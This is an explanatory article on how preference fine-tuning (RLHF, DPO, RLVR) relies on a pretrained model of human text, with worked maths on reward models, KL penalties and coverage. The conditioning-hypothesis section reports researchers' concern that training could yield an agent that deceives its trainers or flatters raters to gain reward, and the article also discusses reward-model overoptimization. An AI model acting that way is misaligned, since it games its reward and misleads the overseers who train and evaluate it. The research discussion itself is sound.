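# How far preference fine-tuning depends on a pretrained model of human behaviour

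## Background: imitation, reward and the KL penalty

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in making AI assistants in which developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust a language model towards the kind of answer people chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before this stage, the model has already learned to continue an enormous quantity of human writing. It therefore already has, in some form, much of what users like in the finished assistant, such as fluency, knowledge and a sense of what a useful reply looks like. If the good behaviour of today's assistants comes largely from imitating people, what would preference training do for an agent that never imitated anyone?

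### Policies, rewards and pretrained models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is a neural network.

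*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater more or less at random, and the temperature swings. Over many episodes the agent learns that heating a cold room brings reward, and it settles into a sensible policy. This agent learns from scratch, starting with random weights and using only its own interaction, with no human demonstrations.

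A language model can be described in the same terms, though less neatly. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. But it gets its first policy differently, through pretraining. Developers train the network on vast amounts of text, mostly from the web, adjusting it to give a higher probability to each next token that people actually wrote. The result is an imitation prior, a policy trained to predict what humans write, from which later training starts.

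A model that has only been pretrained responds oddly in conversation. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

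Supervised fine-tuning closes part of this gap. It still trains the model to imitate text, using the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of carefully prepared questions and answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) in three stages that others copied: supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

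Researchers disagree about how much of the final behaviour comes from the imitation stages. *LIMA*, a paper that Lambert quotes, claims that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this goes too far. He has argued that the base model determines most of the finished system's potential, but he now expects that to hold only where the later training is light. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to pretrain the underlying model, and Lambert expects later training to take a growing share of compute. But because R1 also began from a pretrained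 model, this kind of evidence helps show how much the later stages add to a prior and very little about what they could do without one.

Language models also differ from most agents in a way unrelated to pretraining. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state and can affect many later steps. A robot that stumbles, for example, has to continue from where it landed. In the standard RLHF setup, as Lambert points out, the prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes a completion, the whole completion gets a single score, and the episode ends. The completion has no influence on the next prompt. Developers can treat a long conversation as a longer episode, but the basic recipe does not.

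### Reward models

Unlike the thermostat's reward, the reward for a helpful answer has no known formula, so developers learn it from data. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score an output or a stretch of behaviour. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a labeller looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks one.

To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

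P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the leader's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. The lead is the logarithm of the odds, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people favour A over B by three to one, and B over C by two to one, the predicted odds of A over C are six to one, or about 86%.

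Gradient descent fits the model to comparisons by raising the score of the answer the labeller chose relative to the other one. Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 62%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.47 if the labeller picked A and 0.97 if the labeller picked B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller didn't choose, which is 0.38 after a correct prediction and 0.62 after a wrong one. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the predicted proportions come to match the observed ones about as closely as the network allows.

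The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both answers changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. If every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, the data also don't determine how an answer to one prompt ranks against an answer to another. No set of scores can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A 60–40 split gives the same gap in scores whether all the labellers were slightly torn or two groups of them firmly disagreed.

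The reward model also has a starting point of its own. Developers usually build it from the same instruction-tuned language model that they are about to improve, as Lambert notes, so it begins with whatever pretraining taught that model about text. The imitation prior therefore enters RLHF twice, once in the policy that writes the answers and once in the network that scores them. A developer who gives up human text altogether loses both. (One could keep a pretrained scorer and pair it with a from-scratch policy, which is a different experiment from removing human data everywhere.)

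### KL divergence and the penalty

A reward model approximates human judgement from a finite sample. If training pushes its score far enough, true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. The usual protection is to penalize the policy being trained for moving away from a fixed reference policy. In language models, the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning.

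The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref in a given state, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

where the sum runs over all the actions a. In words: draw actions from π, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under π than under the reference. The result is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

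Take a model that must begin its answer with either "Yes" or "No". The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, like a fair coin, and training has moved the policy to 90% "Yes" and 10% "No". The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Now swap the two policies, so that the average runs over the fair coin:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

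The two figures differ, so KL divergence is a "distance" only in a loose sense, and one has to say which way round it goes. The penalty in RLHF takes the average over the policy in training and measures it relative to the reference. With x for the prompt and y for the completion, the objective in Lambert's book comes to this:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The first term is the expected score from the reward model. The developer sets β, the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat of KL divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further away would raise the score.

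Measured in this direction, the divergence gives a fairly small penalty for dropping a common behaviour and a large one for taking up a behaviour that the reference almost never shows, and the penalty grows the rarer that behaviour was. If training pushes the Yes-or-No model all the way to "Yes", the policy has dropped an answer that the reference gave half the time, but the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (Measured in the other direction, it would be infinite.) If the reference instead gives "No" a chance of one in a million and training raises it to one in two, the divergence is 6.2 nats. If the reference gave "No" no chance at all, the divergence would be infinite for any policy that ever used it.

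Pretraining uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence. Its loss is an average over what people wrote, and minimising it amounts to minimising the divergence of human text relative to the model. This heavily penalises a model for leaving out something that people do write, which is one reason to expect a pretrained model to spread its probability widely, over good answers, bad answers and plant-variety conventions alike. Preference fine-tuning can then remove much of this with only a small KL penalty.

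The expected divergences at each token add up over an answer. A shift of 0.02 nats per token is barely noticeable in any one word choice, but over 500 tokens it comes to 10 nats. Practitioners therefore talk of a KL budget, the total divergence from the reference model that training is allowed.

The KL divergence can be computed from any reference policy, whether it resembles a person or presses buttons at random, but the reasons for penalising it depend on the reference. Lambert gives two reasons for the penalty. The pretrained model starts with many abilities, and unrestrained optimisation could take it too far from them. There is also the danger of overoptimisation. An agent trained from scratch starts with a random policy that isn't worth preserving, but its reward model is just as fallible, and probably more so if it also started from random weights.

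### From Atari to assistants, and the new companies

Reward learning from human feedback was first applied to agents that did not start from a model of human behaviour. Lambert's short history begins with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions as it performed them. The history's main reference is the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, who learned a reward from human comparisons between stretches of behaviour and used it to train agents in Atari games. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* brought the method to language models and established much of the vocabulary still in use, including KL distances. Researchers then applied the method to summarising text and, with InstructGPT in 2022, to following instructions in general. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT. Direct preference optimization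 (DPO), introduced in May 2023, addresses the same problem without a separate reward model. By then, preference learning was mainly used to adjust a pretrained language model while keeping it close to its starting point.

In 2026 investors put more than $2 billion into two companies that plan to build agents by other methods. London-based Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026). AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its valuation at $3.5 billion before the investment.

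Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, has the most ambitious version of the from-scratch plan: a system that discovers knowledge and skills through reinforcement learning "without relying on human data". AMI Labs plans to train world models, which predict the results of actions, on data from cameras and other sensors. Agents would use these models to plan, subject to safety guardrails. Such an agent could learn a great deal from recordings of the world, including recordings of people, without ever having a policy that imitates people. Both companies are young, and their stated aims are not evidence that either approach works.

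Silver's case for discarding human data also challenges preference training. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) recounts move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to AlphaGo's win. If people like them had supplied the preference comparisons, they might well have ranked it below other moves, and a reward model fitted to their choices would have learned to do the same, whatever policy it was training.

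## How RLHF and DPO reweight the pretrained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes preference training as selecting the behaviour people want from the very wide range a pretrained model already has. For example, if half of all people believe a misconception, a language model that imitates people well will repeat it in roughly half of its answers about it, but its developers want the model to know about the misconception without asserting it. "Selecting" is close to a literal description of the mathematics, because the best policy under the KL-regularized objective is the reference policy with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward.

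### Deriving the optimum

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. That divergence is itself an average over answers y drawn from π, so both terms fit inside one average:

E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves it in the same place. The reward term r/β equals ln exp(r/β), so it can move into the denominator of the logarithm. The task is now to minimise

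E[ ln( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the values in the denominator added up to one. They generally don't, so call their sum over all possible answers Z(x) and divide by it. That gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the rewards, but not on π, so training can only reduce the first term. That term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

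The result is older than RLHF for language models, and Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on robot control as one of its precursors. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions. The derivation doesn't depend on π_ref resembling a person, and it works equally well for a uniform reference.

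### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to fix a dripping tap, and the model has only three possible answers: call a plumber, tighten the handle, or replace a worn washer, with instructions for doing so. The reference policy nearly always gives one of the first two, but the reward model scores the washer answer highest.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
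|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Tighten | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Washer | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.29 × e¹ = 0.79 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. They add up to Z = 1.69, and dividing each weight by Z gives the fourth column. Halving β squares each exponential factor, so the washer answer's factor rises from 20 to 403.

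Under the reference policy, the washer answer is 1/70 as likely as the plumber answer. To become equally likely after fine-tuning, it needs a reward lead of β × ln 70, or about 4.25β. Its actual lead is 3 points, which is too little at β = 1 and more than enough at β = 0.5.

The optimal policy balances expected reward against the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. At β = 1, it has an expected reward of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.30 nats, for a net value of 0.52. The untrained reference policy has no penalty, so its net value is its expected reward of 0.32. A policy that always gave the washer answer would get the full 3 points, but its penalty of 4.6 nats would give it a net value of −1.6, lower than the reference policy's.

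If we add an answer with a reward of 100 and a reference probability of exactly zero, its optimal probability is still zero, since zero times e¹⁰⁰ is zero. If its reference probability were one in a million, the same reward would give it almost all of the probability. The formula therefore treats impossible answers very differently from rare ones. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens a positive probability, and Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their main theorem. The formula doesn't establish whether training can find rare, high-reward answers.

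Comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to all three rewards multiplies every weight, and Z, by the same factor, so the optimum doesn't change.

### From the optimum to DPO

A developer can't compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts β ln(π/π_ref) from the score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

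DPO has the same target but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Anyone with both the optimal policy and the reference policy could therefore recover the reward, apart from the unknown Z term. In the tap example at β = 1, the log ratio is ln(0.119/0.01) = 2.48 for the washer answer and ln(0.414/0.70) = −0.52 for the plumber answer. The true rewards are 3 and 0, so both log ratios are too low by 0.52, which is ln Z.

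The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The answers A and B share a prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln( π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β ln( π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. For washer against plumber, the difference is 2.48 − (−0.52) = 3, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the washer answer is 95%, exactly as the original rewards imply.

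The optimal policy is still unknown. DPO puts the network in training, π_θ, in its place and adjusts the network until it predicts the labellers' choices. If w is the answer the labeller chose and l is the one the labeller rejected, the loss for one comparison is

−ln σ( β ln( π_θ(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β ln( π_θ(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

This is the usual reward-model loss with a log ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call β ln(π_θ/π_ref) the implicit reward, since the same network serves as both policy and reward model. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In their experiments, the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

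The reference policy is easier to see in the loss after grouping the terms differently. Inside σ, β multiplies

[ ln π_θ(w | x) − ln π_θ(l | x) ] − [ ln π_ref(w | x) − ln π_ref(l | x) ]

The second bracket is a fixed offset for each pair. With the washer answer chosen over the plumber answer, it is ln(0.01/0.70), or −4.25. A policy that made the two answers equally likely would have moved 4.25 nats towards the washer answer, and at β = 1 it would predict that 98.6% of labellers prefer that answer. If the true figure is 95%, the policy has moved too far. DPO can therefore match the labellers' preference rate exactly and still produce a model that gives the rejected answer more than three and a half times as often as the preferred one.

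With a lower β, a response's low probability under the reference model counts less against it. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At β = 0.1, a three-point lead in reward raises a response's log-odds over another by 30 nats, enough to overcome odds of ten trillion to one against it in the reference model.

The reference model also affects the data, since in the standard recipe people compare answers sampled from π_ref. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose answers came from an unidentified model, so they made a substitute reference by fine-tuning a pretrained model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit, imposed through the reference model. A DPO training loop has no explicit KL penalty,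 but a developer still has to choose which model to use as the reference.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalising. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that π* has this form. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the posterior is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

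The tap example shows that this can be taken literally. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the target distribution unchanged and turns the exponentials into acceptance probabilities of 5% for plumber, 13.5% for tighten and 100% for washer. If we sample answers from the reference policy and keep each with its acceptance probability, we keep about 8% of the samples, of which 41% are plumber, 47% tighten and 12% washer. This is the distribution that RLHF aims for at β = 1, obtained by filtering without further training. At β = 0.5 the acceptance probabilities are squared, as if the same evidence had been applied twice, and we keep fewer than 2% of samples.

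Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to explain the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search. They call this distribution collapse and cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained only for reward lost fluency and variety. By their account, methods that minimise divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF, and they conclude that RLHF works because it minimises this divergence rather than because it maximises reward.

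That argument depends on the reference model's outputs having a variety worth keeping. A thermostat would lose nothing by always taking the single best action. Korbak and colleagues grant in a footnote that there is a case for wanting only the best output in translation or summarisation, though they think a full distribution still has benefits there.

### The conditioning hypothesis

The Bayesian reading concerns a probability distribution, but Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask what kind of system the training produces. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the trained model still predicts text, but under a particular condition, such as "the following answer is very helpful". They worry that training could instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deceiving its trainers. If the hypothesis is true, developers can make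 the model safer by choosing the condition carefully. If the result is an agent, they have no reason to expect that changing the condition will stop it from pursuing its goal.

Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail. A pretrained model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training could repurpose it to choose the model's own outputs. Training might also favour the simplest network that scores well, regardless of the starting point. An agent with a simple goal, which works out what the raters want and supplies it, could then be simpler than a predictor with a complicated condition built into its weights. They think the hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the starting point has a lasting effect on the trained model, because the main reason to believe it is that training began with a predictor.

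Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model learns. A reward of 1 for a cat in a camera frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to the condition "there is a cat in the frame". With a finite β this condition is soft. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of a cat by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But a reward for beautiful images could teach the model to predict a more beautiful world, whatever the rater finds beautiful, or the work of someone trying to flatter the rater. All of these might score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which would at least make the intended update explicit.

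### Where a finite training run ends

The formula for π* gives the policy that maximises the objective, but a real run may not reach it, because it uses a network of limited size, a limited number of samples and an optimiser that may stop early. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the posterior. Rare answers may also never be sampled. With one sample for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, an answer that the model gives one time in a million would have about a 3% chance of appearing. PPO can't reinforce an answer that is never sampled, although rewarding similar answers might make it more likely.

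An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows that the choice of algorithm also matters, because two methods with the same objective can produce different policies. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, then trained it to continue the first few words of a review with positive sentiment. A classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method obtained at each KL distance. DPO obtained more than PPO at every distance, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. In theory, π* gives the highest reward attainable at any given distance, so PPO had not reached the optimum even with the true reward. The comparison used small models and came from the inventors of DPO, so it is weak evidence about how large the gap is in well-tuned systems.

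Mode collapse is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian reading. Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so a 60 to 40 split should still be 60 to 40 after training. Hubinger and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one way of getting high reward and neglect others that may be just as good. They take this as a sign that such models could differ from the Bayesian limit in other, more worrying ways. Their evidence for the hypothesis is modest. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger models ended up with more true reward mainly because they had started with more, as one would expect if RLHF updates a prior. Hubinger and colleagues admit that other accounts would probably predict the same result.

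In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead interpret RLHF as a form of imitation learning, in which the model imitates the answers that labellers chose. They fit a policy of the form π_ref × exp(r)/Z to the chosen answers. To derive the usual reward-model loss from this, they replace the reference distribution with an equal mixture of the two answers in each comparison.

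That replacement makes a large difference in the tap example. Suppose labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model compare pairs of answers sampled from the reference policy. The answers they choose will be about 60% plumber, 38% tighten and 2% washer. An answer can win only the comparisons it appears in, so its share of the wins is at most double its reference probability. A model that imitated the winners would give the washer answer 2% of the time, while RLHF at β = 1 would raise it to 12%. Xiao and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and RLHF should share an optimum, and they attribute the difference in practice to incomplete data and limited computation. The arithmetic suggests that some of the difference would remain even with unlimited data and computation. The arithmetic is also consistent with the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, where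 fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model.

### Human text in both factors

The optimum multiplies two factors, π_ref and exp(r/β). Human text usually shapes both in a language model, because the reward model also starts from a pretrained network. Often the reward model's only new part is a linear layer that turns the network's internal summary of an answer into a single score. In the film-review experiment, the policy and the learned reward model both started from GPT-2-large, and the classifier that supplied the true reward was also a pretrained language model.

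Building the scorer from the same pretrained model as the policy complicates the Bayesian picture, because the evidence is then not independent of the prior. If pretraining left that model unable to distinguish a correct repair from a plausible wrong one, the policy may produce both, and the scorer may have trouble telling them apart. The labellers' comparisons can correct this, but only as far as the scorer generalises from the cases they judged.

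In RLHF, an experimenter can separate pretraining's contributions to the policy and the reward model by starting only one of the two networks from random weights. DPO doesn't allow that experiment because the same network serves as both the policy and the implicit reward, so both would start from random weights.

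## What the pretrained starting point contributes beyond the penalty

In a standard RLHF run, the supervised fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty, so it is easy to attribute effects of the starting weights to the penalty. A developer can separate the two roles by starting from a pretrained model with no KL penalty, or by starting from random weights and penalizing divergence from a human-like reference. The starting weights largely determine which answers the policy produces early in training, and therefore which answers can earn a reward at all. The penalty adjusts the reward for each of those answers.

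### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability a policy already gives to the good behaviour that training should find. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with four possible actions, only one of them right, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it gets all 20 steps right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion tries. A pretrained model that is right 80% of the time at each step succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 tries. The pretrained model is 3.2 times as likely to be right at each step, which makes it nearly 13 billion times as likely to complete the whole task.

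A single unfamiliar step can undo most of this advantage. If the model has an 80% chance of choosing the right action at each of 19 steps but a one-in-a-million chance at the remaining step, it succeeds about once in 69 million tries.

Poor coverage stops learning altogether in the algorithms developers now use for reasoning models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one success, the successful answer gets a score of about +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The pretrained model in the example has a 17% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, while the random agent would need roughly 70 billion groups to get its first success.

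The KL penalty can't make up for this. At β = 0.1, as in the camera example, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. With the pretrained model as both start and reference, the optimal policy succeeds 99.6% of the time, up from 1.2%. With the random policy as both, the optimal policy succeeds about once in 50 million tries. If β is cut to 0.0001, the optimal policy succeeds practically every time in either case, but the random agent still needs about a trillion tries to get its first reward.

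### A lower bound on the cost of exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer above its probability under the reference:

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

For a policy that always completes the 20-step task, C is 87 relative to the pretrained model and 1.1 trillion relative to the random one.

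They count the answers an algorithm sends for scoring separately from the samples it draws from the model. In their hardest cases, any algorithm that scores only a small share of all possible answers must draw on the order of C samples, or a number exponential in 1/β if that is smaller. The exponential term appears because a strong penalty keeps the optimal policy from giving rare answers much probability.

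Even with poor coverage, an algorithm that selects informative answers can learn from few human scores, though it then needs more computation. The algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose draws many pairs of answers from the reference model and collects scores only for pairs that differ in some new way from those already scored. Ordinary online DPO collects scores for whatever it samples, so poor coverage can mean that it needs both more human scores and more computation.

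The theorem assumes a simple kind of policy, roughly like a language model with every layer frozen except the last, in which training multiplies the reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. An answer's features are available to the algorithm only after it samples that answer. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer, which is a worst case. Real tasks often include hints, such as partial credit or an easier problem of the same type.

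Foster and colleagues also define coverage one step at a time. In the 20-step task, this gives a coefficient of 4 for the random agent and 1.25 for the pretrained model. A second result shows that if the optimal policy has a suitable step-by-step form and the algorithm can resume from partial answers, the work required depends on the per-step coefficient and grows only polynomially. They present this as a proof of concept. An agent therefore needs either coverage or some structure that replaces it, and the mathematics does not require the coverage to come from human text.

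### Training without a KL term

Much of the evidence since 2025 comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a way of training language models to reason. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, and the result determines the reward. RLVR needs no learned reward model, so human text influences the trained model mainly through the starting policy.

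*DAPO* (2025), an open-source recipe, has no KL term in its objective. It still uses clipping, which is based on the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio leaves a set range, the update stops pushing it further. This slows the policy's changes but doesn't pull it back towards the original model. DAPO also raises the top of the range, so that rare tokens have more room to become common, and discards prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses this recipe as its baseline.

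NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping a small KL penalty, and says that dropping it mostly suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and found that a penalty with β = 0.0001 kept the outputs varied and the training stable. At that setting, a divergence of 10 nats subtracts only 0.001 from the objective. Even so, the KL term came to dominate as training went on, so NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. After such a reset, the penalty holds the policy near a model that reinforcement learning has already changed, and the original model influences the policy only through the weights.

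Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a less favourable result when they added a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 to GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems when it had 128 attempts at each. The value of a small penalty is unsettled, because the two teams used different models and data, and NVIDIA changed several settings between stages of its run. Both teams got large accuracy gains with little or no penalty, but RLHF may still need one because a learned reward model is much easier to exploit than a program that checks maths answers.

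### Why the policy stays close anyway

Even without a penalty, the policy tends to stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term, and tested them on unrelated skills. As the models improved at the new task, the GRPO models kept almost all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

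A toy task illustrates their explanation. A network is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, when shown a 4, the starting network answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% of the time, and an odd digit the remaining 40%. A policy that always answers "8" is always correct, and its divergence from the starting network is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats. A policy that drops the odd answers and keeps "4" and "8" in their original proportion, at 83% and 17%, is also always correct. Its divergence is only 0.51 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Supervised training can pull the network towards whatever labels it is given, including "8" every time. Reinforcement learning reweights answers sampled from the network itself, so it tends towards the closer solution.

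Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, given pass-or-fail rewards and some conditions on the set of available policies, policy gradient methods converge to the successful policy closest to the starting one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a different idealisation, in which the policy without a KL term collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. Here the model would answer "4" every time, a divergence of 0.69 nats. The formula for π* implies that a tiny positive β would preserve the five-to-one ratio of "4" to "8", so even a very weak penalty could matter for variety. In both analyses, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

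Suppose the same task starts from a random network that gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance. For an image of an even digit, the closest policy that always earns the reward names each even digit 20% of the time, so it calls a 4 an "8" as often as a "4". The reward doesn't depend on naming the exact digit. The pretrained network could already do that, and reinforcement learning preserved the ability.

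To find out which part of reinforcement learning was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a method that samples from the model but learns only from correct answers, and another that learns from right and wrong answers written elsewhere. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference seems to come from sampling the model's own outputs. Divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted how much a network forgot, with an R² of 0.96 in the toy task (the figure Lambert cites) and 0.71 in language models. When they trained a network with supervised learning on the closest set of correct labels, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They say they don't know why larger divergences cause forgetting, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

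### New abilities or sharper old ones

If reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, it might not teach the model anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

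Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and drops the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only one.

A common reply is that such runs are too short, or that they use subjects already heavily covered in the base model's training. The main evidence offered is ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs, which *BroRL* (2025) cites as showing that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. According to *Scaling Up RL*, about 16,000 GPU-hours of training raised average single-attempt scores by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

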